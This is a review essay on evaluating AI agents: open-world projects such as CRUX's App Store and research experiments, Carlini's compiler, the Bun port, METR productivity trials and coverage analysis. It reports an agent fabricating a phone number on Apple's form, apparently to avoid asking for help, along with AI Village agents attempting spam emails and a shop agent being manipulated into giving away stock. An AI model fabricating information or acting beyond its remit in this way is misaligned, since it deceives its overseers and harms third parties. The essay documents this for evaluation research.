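| Method of judgement | Automatic tests | Close reading of what the agent did |

The Pokémon project ran in a closed environment, but it still counts as this kind of evaluation because it was a single long task and people judged it by watching how the agent played. Whether a set of tasks counts can also depend on who grades it. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional assignments, for expert graders, but many published results come from a version that uses a language model as the grader and works much more like an ordinary benchmark.

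An agent can do real work without the project being an evaluation. For example, Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, but mainly to fix them. Kapoor and colleagues count such projects as evaluations only if someone systematically and publicly documents what the agent did.

### How benchmarks understate ability

Benchmark scores can be too high, but they can also be too low, even when the tests are fair. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent able to do a task may still be marked as failing because a website shows it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), limits how often it can send requests, or has a button that doesn't respond properly. Nobody can step in every time across hundreds of tasks, but in a single project a person can clear the obstacle and see whether the agent manages the rest.

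Evaluators also can't spend much on each benchmark task. One of the projects described below cost about $20,000. At that price per task, testing one model on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost $10 million, so evaluators give agents far smaller budgets and may never see what the agents could do with more.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are needed only to measure average performance. For early warning, they want to know the best an agent can do under favourable conditions, because an ability that is expensive and needs some help today may soon be cheap and common.

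This is a good argument for helping the agent past obstacles, but which obstacles are incidental depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A CAPTCHA has little to do with whether an agent can build an app. But an agent trying to rent servers and earn money without help would have to get past defences that include CAPTCHAs and identity checks, and if an evaluator handles these, the test measures what the agent and a person can do together.

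### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues run a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which aims to conduct open-world evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

The researchers asked for a simple app because they were more interested in the work of publishing it than in the code. The agent had to set up the certificates that identify the developer, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's questionnaires and submit the app for review. SWE-bench tests none of this, although the medical practice's booking service would need similar work.

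The agent got a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers then did two practice runs that stopped before submitting anything to Apple. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. The same knowledge could undermine a test of a model's behaviour, because a model might behave better when it knows someone is testing it.

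The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app 10 days later. People stepped in five times. In four cases, the cause was a crash in the scaffold or one of Apple's rules, such as its block on simulated clicks in the windows that confirm a login. The fifth was avoidable because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. After it asked for help, it found a saved access key and carried on.

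From the logs, the researchers also learned that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, which they had missed during the run. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that it may have done this to avoid asking for help, since they had said they would count its requests. Apple still approved the app, though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval, like a pass from SWE-bench's tests, is only rough evidence of quality.

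The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, the agent started passing these checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, because a spammer could repeat the process cheaply. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the researchers couldn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

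### Research questions with unpublished answers

A later CRUX experiment tested much harder work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central question of a research paper that was finished but not yet public. The people who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

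The evaluation used research questions from two papers. The first is whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second is how to build a detector that warns when a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate GPU credits, and internet access.

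The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People repaired a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the experiments. Before the runs, the researchers surveyed 12 colleagues, and most of those who answered the question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

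The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

Part of the reason is in the logs. Within 14 hours, the agent working on the detector had considered six approaches and given up on all of them after small tests, mostly on data with artificial changes. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

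Both agents could ask for reviews from other AI systems, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been grounds for automatic rejection.

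To check whether OpenClaw had caused these problems, the researchers repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a better dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

These results have several limitations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and had co-authored the evaluation. Some of the team that designed the experiment are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report finding nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Nobody measured how a human researcher would have done in six days, and the original authors had taken much longer.

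Reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the scores are so low and the complaints so specific. Kirgis and colleagues also published the reviews, so other experts can dispute the reviewers' judgments. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. The experiment shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a competent researcher with the same time and resources.

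### A compiler and a port

Software companies have run much larger projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They worked without internet access for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The model usage cost just under $20,000.

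The resulting compiler can compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, for three families of processor. It also passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried. But it is still far from a replacement for an ordinary compiler. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking parts that had worked.

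The agents chose what to work on next without step-by-step direction from Carlini, but he still contributed a lot. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment, and he added stricter checks when the agents began to break existing features. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in Linux, he built a system that compiled most of the files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler, so each agent could look for faults in a different part of the code. Because Carlini supplied this method, we can't tell from the project whether the agents could have thought of it themselves.

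Anthropic published the compiler's code, so outsiders could examine it, and their reactions varied. Chris Lattner, known for the compiler project LLVM and the language Swift, was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Others complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the simple program that beginners write first. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement came from people judging different things. The project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks towards a well-defined goal, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software ready for general use.

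The second project changed software that people already relied on. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate it from the language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to manage much of a program's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

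Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to rewrite them in Rust. He did it in 11 days with Claude, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He began with a three-hour discussion in which he and Claude worked out how to express the Zig code in Rust. He then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

At first, the agents undid one another's work by running commands that affected the whole repository. Sumner had Claude change the instructions and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents on each. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled and looked fine but would have freed the same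 memory twice.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the translated code compiled at first, and the agents spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks. Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he found a mistake, he usually changed the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

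The port has had a more demanding test than the compiler, because people use it. Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supports Sumner's first claim. Willison's check doesn't show whether the new version has fewer bugs than the old one.

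Bun was also an unusually favourable project for agents. The old program showed exactly how the new one should behave, and its tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Sumner deliberately kept the old structure, which left the agents few design decisions. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-specified change under an expert's supervision. It provides little evidence about whether they could have designed Bun, or whether someone who knew less about Bun could have supervised them.

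### Objections and replies

Kapoor and colleagues accept much of the criticism that evaluations like these are only anecdotes. With only one or two runs, luck may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does, so a single project can't rank them. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly. If the agent uses the internet, it may find an answer someone has posted, and more answers will have been posted a year later. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss important events, as the CRUX team at first missed the phone number.

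Their main reply is that standardising a task removes some of what makes real work difficult. They recommend using open-world evaluations alongside benchmarks to find out what an agent can do, rather than which agent is best.

A single long project may still help compare models when the differences between them are large. Carlini gave the compiler project to each model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. Differences that large probably reflect real progress, though better tests and scaffolding may have contributed. One project can't show which of two almost equally good models is better.

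It can also be hard to tell how much of a result the agent deserves credit for. Kapoor and colleagues reply that human help lets them see past incidental obstacles, and that careful records can show who did what. Such records work well for the app, where people stepped in only five times, but less well for the compiler and Bun, where expert decisions about tests and procedures shaped everything the agents did. A list of interventions wouldn't show how the agents would have done with worse tests.

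Many reports also come from people with an interest in the result. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the models they used. Sumner discloses this at the start of his account, and Carlini describes his compiler's faults at length. But readers can't tell from a candid account of one project how many others failed and were never written up.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations:

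- **Define the ability being measured.** Evaluators should also say what would follow from a success. This might have prevented some of the argument about the compiler.
- **Record human help.** People may deal with incidental obstacles, but should report when, why and how they did so.
- **Analyse and publish the logs.** Outsiders can then check the conclusions and look for things the evaluators missed.
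- **Monitor the agent during the run.** A second agent could flag problems as they happen. In AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
- **Do practice runs.** These reveal faults in the scaffold and hidden assumptions about the task.
- **Report the cost.** Agents often do better with more money, so readers need to know how much a result took.

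These six recommendations are sensible, but some are hard to combine with other aims. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't release the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the original paper was still unpublished, which was also what made the question a fair test. None of the recommendations deals directly with unreported failures. Evaluators could help by announcing a project before it starts and committing to publish the result.

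### What one success and one failure establish

The app experiment proves that an agent can get an app into the App Store, given the accounts and a little help. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed. One success is compatible with anything from an unreliable agent to an almost perfect one, since even an agent with a 5% success rate would succeed in about one attempt in 20.

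An unreliable agent is enough to pose some risks. At $25 per attempt, a spammer whose agent succeeded 5% of the time would pay about $500 for each published app, plus the cost of monitoring and human help. The same success rate would be useless for other purposes, such as running the booking service.

Success may also depend on whether the people an agent deals with are friendly or trying to exploit it. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop. The first version lost money. A later one made a weekly profit, which is closer to the resource acquisition in OpenAI's old Medium level than anything in SWE-bench is. But Wall Street Journal journalists who set out to manipulate it persuaded it to give away its stock.

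Two failures are even weaker evidence about success rates. If agents could write an acceptable paper 78% of the time, two independent attempts would still both fail about 5% of the time. At a success rate of 30%, the median estimate in the pre-experiment survey, both would fail about half the time, so the rejections should hardly have surprised the people who took part.

Beyond the count of research failures, the logs show why the agents failed. They gave up on good ideas too early and didn't start again when reviews were bad. Broken tools and lack of money weren't the cause, and a different model in a different scaffold made similar mistakes. This suggests a real weakness in judgement among the leading models of mid-2026, though it may not last, and someone else might have got better work out of the same models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on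 more papers.

Their experiment is still much closer than SWE-bench to OpenAI's old definition of High autonomy, which concerned open-ended machine-learning research. The result counts against the claim that the tested agents could reliably do such research on their own, but two questions are far too few to rule it out. A model that can't write a good paper alone could also speed up AI research if people chose the questions and it did the engineering.

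## Measuring AI's effect on working software teams

A company that pays for coding agents usually wants to know how much more its developers achieve with them, a gain researchers call uplift. Some researchers run experiments that randomly vary when developers may use AI, and others study the records developers leave as they work.

### Randomised trials

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can be misleading, because the keenest users may have been more productive to begin with. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose the tasks on which developers may use AI. With enough tasks, those in the two groups should be about equally difficult, so a large difference in working time is probably due to AI.

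*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. They did 246 tasks in mature projects that they had known for an average of five years. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

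Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before they started, they predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The measured slowdown is out of date, since the models are from early 2025. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many productivity claims rely on asking people how much faster they have become.

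Other trials give everyone the same task, so programmers can't pick tasks that suit the tool, and their times are easy to compare. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a test of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which programmers had to write a small web server as quickly as possible. But writing a small server from scratch is very different from changing a large project that other people depend on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments that found speed-ups of 21–56% on isolated tasks, so the kind of task may explain much of the difference from METR's result.

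### Why METR's second trial became unreliable

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It eventually had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the raw results, along with a warning that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect:

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
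|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without it. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

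One developer told METR that he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Leaving out such tasks can make a trial underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

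METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, although only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses it and finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Reweighting can help only if the tasks in the data resemble the ones developers held back.

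It also became harder to measure how long a task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they had AI, so the finished work wasn't always comparable. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

METR is redesigning the study, and each alternative it has considered has a drawback. More people might accept the rules of a shorter, better-paid trial, but it would cover less of a developer's normal work. Letting some developers use AI on all their tasks and others on none would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. Giving everyone fixed tasks would solve the selection problem but bring back the artificial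 conditions of the Copilot trial.

METR also uses surveys, which it considers flawed but useful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of their work. These can be very different. If a developer uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the speed-up is tenfold. But if the developer would not have made the chart without AI, the gain in value is only what the chart is worth.

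### Following one company through its adoption of AI

Records of ordinary work avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The company gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

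In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rises by 50% while those coworkers' output rises by 20%, this method attributes a gain of 25% to AI (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

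The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. The rest of the 2.09 multiplier comes from company-wide changes.

This evidence is weaker than a good randomised trial's because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and they may have used it most when they had a lot of suitable work. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat the whole company's rapid growth in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. That is plausible, but it leaves a wide range of possible gains.

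A public target also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but they don't seem to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The age of the code mattered more than the seniority of the engineers. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI didn't help developers working on mature projects. The company let developers use AI tools without limits and encouraged them to experiment, so He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

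Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

The proportion of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the proportion that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a merge is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people read the code, and METR's study found that open-source maintainers would reject many patches that pass tests. Code that is hard to maintain can also stay in place for years without anyone reversing it.

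By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If those had taken none of the developers' time, they could have produced about ten times as many pull requests as before. They produced about twice as many, so they were probably still spending a lot of time instructing the AI and checking and correcting its output, or on work that never appears in a pull request.

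### From more code to more useful software

Pull requests are only one step towards software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. It counts commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The total gain rose to 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

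Demirer and colleagues report that the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or versions published for others to use, by 30%. Commits rose by 180%, so there were more than twice as many per release. Some of those commits may improve the releases, so the 30% figure could understate the benefit. It is still a better guide than the 180% figure to how much more software reaches the public.

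Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function shows how this limits output. If *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both have equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

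The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, and other weights would change the limit. The limit would rise if agents took over more of what people now do, such as deciding what to build or whether it is ready.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't. People have limited time for apps, so flat usage doesn't prove the new ones are worthless, and some may have replaced worse ones. But if AI had greatly increased the amount of software people want, total usage would probably have gone up.

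### Records from inside AI companies

The records most relevant to autonomy come from companies that use AI to develop AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

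According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

Anthropic bases the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and uses its own models as raters. A model might credit Claude with a decision that two researchers made in an unrecorded conversation, or count a task as finished because of a confident report. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

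Even if every task were rated correctly, the share that Claude leads wouldn't measure productivity. If a team leads 100 tasks a month and has Claude lead another 35 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share in a simple count of tasks rises to 26%. Yet Claude hasn't taken over any of the team's earlier work, and the extra jobs may be worth very little. A similar rise could also mean that Claude had taken over a quarter of the team's most important work.

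OpenAI records how often agents succeed at research tasks without help. By October, the success rate had risen to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports success rates of 35% for launching training runs and 79% for monitoring them.

OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose half of the tasks involve monitoring training runs, with a success rate of about 79%, and half involve writing software to run models, with a success rate of 25%. The overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to about 66% without any change in the model. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder problems, which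 could lower the rate.

Agents' activity has grown much faster than their unaided success. In October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that OpenAI has cautioned that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that OpenAI's figures show how far agents are from doing research on their own. From January to July, the agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row about 22% of the time, if the results were independent. Research projects involve many more than ten steps, although an agent that notices its mistakes can often fix them.

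In his November follow-up, Naam adds data from Google, where agents reach 80% success on tasks that take about nine minutes. His adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people whose times METR uses. If the full tenfold difference applied here, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3. The remaining gap could reflect messier tasks, errors in the extrapolation, or both.

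A low unaided success rate also doesn't always mean the agent was incapable. A researcher may step in because the plan has changed or because giving a hint is faster than waiting. Naam adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools, but nobody can know exactly how many of the interrupted runs would have succeeded.

### Uplift and autonomy

An agent can save people a lot of time even if it never finishes a task alone. Suppose a task takes a developer three hours by hand. With an agent, the developer spends half an hour explaining the task and checking the result, then an hour fixing the agent's work. The task now takes half as long, but the agent's unaided success rate is zero.

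An agent that often succeeds alone may also save very little. Let *T* be the time the task takes by hand, *p* the chance that the agent succeeds, and *c* the time a person spends giving instructions and checking. If the person has to start again after every failure, the expected time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

This is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a three-hour task and OpenAI's 46% success rate, the person saves time only if instructing and checking take less than about 83 minutes. Checking can take a long time because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that need substantial correction, as TechRadar reports of OpenAI's agents.

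AI slowed down the developers in METR's 2025 trial on average, but the trial couldn't show that the models were unable to work alone. In early results from METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, passed the tests in 38% of its unaided runs on tasks from two large open-source projects.

An agent may also work alone on something that nobody needs. In the CRUX experiment, an agent published a breathing-exercise app with very little help, which was good evidence of autonomy even if nobody ever downloaded the app.

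At the company that He and colleagues studied, people decided what to build and could correct or stop the agent, so the data don't show what it would have done on its own. A count of pull requests therefore helps little in assessing whether a model could rent servers and keep itself running.

Uplift still matters for risk because a person may want to use AI for something dangerous, and because faster AI research could bring dangerous abilities sooner. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of that contribution came from AI assisting human researchers.

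These estimates are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and says that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at up to 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

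An AI's help and its independent work may also become harder to tell apart. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher said that the main idea was his but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae. A measure of unaided success would not count that suggestion, although the idea might have failed without it.

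## How to judge whether coverage is adequate

Benchmarks, long projects, trials and company records each leave gaps, and an evaluator could use all of them and still have no evidence about the ability that matters for a decision. Designers of school exams and job tests have faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and many of their methods also work for agents.

### Relevant tasks and representative tasks

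Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test. He describes two main threats to it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something other than that ability. For example, difficult prose in a science exam lowers the scores of students who know the science but read poorly, and a famous passage in a reading exam raises the scores of students who already know it.

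Unfair tests and memorised fixes make SWE-bench scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. The benchmark would still cover too little of AI autonomy if evaluators repaired every task.

Messick adds that tasks should be representative as well as relevant, so that together they cover all the important parts of the ability. Every SWE-bench task is relevant to autonomous software engineering, because an agent that builds software will have to fix bugs. But 500 relevant tasks can still leave out most of the work of building software.

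Test designers can identify the important parts of a job through a job analysis, which studies what people in the job do. They can also ask what separates experts from everyone else, and Messick notes that this usually points to different tasks. For example, a developer may spend most of the week on routine changes but earn a senior salary for the brief conversations in which she talks clients out of bad ideas. Two careful evaluators could therefore weight the same tasks very differently.

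Exam designers write a test outline that lists the content the test should contain. According to the textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats*, comparing a test with its outline can reveal missing content and content that doesn't belong.

### From a decision to a table

For AI agents, the same approach leads to a procedure with seven steps:

1. State the decision, and what result would change it.
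2. Define the target distribution: the range of tasks the decision depends on, with a weight for each kind.
3. Split it into abilities, such as designing software, and conditions, such as a vague goal or a live service.
4. Assign each test task to the cells of the resulting table that it represents.
5. Count the tasks in each cell and compare the counts with the weights.
6. Look for important cells with few tasks or none.
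7. Check whether scores predict outcomes outside the benchmark.

Suppose the medical practice wants to know whether an agent could build its booking service and run it for a year, with a person looking in once a week. The middle column below is an invented job analysis, and the last column uses the mix of tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Work | Share of the job | SWE-bench Verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
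| Fixing faults | 20% | about 435 |
| Adding features | 30% | about 45 |
| Reorganising code | 5% | about 20 |
| Deploying and running the service | 30% | 0 |
| Dealing with staff and patients | 15% | 0 |

About 87% of the tasks represent a fifth of the job, and 45% of the job has no tasks, so adding more SWE-bench tasks wouldn't improve coverage. The practice may not even need to run all 500. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) divided benchmark tasks into groups by features such as repository, length and whether the issue includes an error message, then picked from each group in turn. In one example, 100 tasks gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the result on all 500, and the cost fell from $225 to $47. The smaller set predicts only the SWE-bench score, but the practice could spend the savings on tests for the parts of the job that have none.

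The procedure includes conditions because the filled rows also need checking. The 45 or so feature requests are for modest additions to large, well-tested programs, whereas the practice's agent would be adding features to a small program it had written itself.

The weights depend on the decision. Shares of working time are reasonable when each piece of work has its own value, as in the booking service. They can mislead when someone is assessing a route to harm, because an agent has to complete every step. Suppose renting a server involves four steps, and an agent independently succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time. It completes all three 73% of the time, so if nobody has tested the fourth, its success rate for the whole route could be anywhere from 0% to 73%. If the untested step is an identity check that takes a person two minutes, weighting by time would make it look unimportant.

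Total scores cause a similar problem. Messick points out that when a test places students in remedial algebra or calculus, a total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. An alternative is to require a minimum in each skill. The practice should probably set minimums too, since an agent that deletes appointments is unacceptable even if it fixes bugs very well.

The last step is to compare the evaluation results with real work. METR's study of whether maintainers would merge patches that passed the tests did this, and found that test scores overstated how many would be merged. The practice could run a small version by writing down how many of its next 50 real requests it expects the agent to complete, then having someone judge the results. It should compare predictions with results row by row, because errors in different rows can cancel out and leave the total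 correct.

### Benchmarks and the US job market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to map agent benchmarks onto human work. It compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and what people do in them.

They built two lists of categories from the database. One divides work into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, with occupations and specific duties below them. The other divides it into activities, such as getting information or coordinating other people's work, with 41 at its most detailed level. For larger benchmarks they drew a sample of tasks, adding five at a time until new tasks stopped adding many categories. GPT-5 then read each task and listed every category it involved. A benchmark's coverage is the percentage of categories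 that at least one of its tasks falls into:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 17.4% | 29.3% |
| Terminal-Bench (2025 version) | 232 | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. SWE-bench covers 3 of the 23 job families and 7 of the 41 activities. GDPval has less than a tenth as many tasks but covers more than three times as many of each, because its tasks come from many professions.

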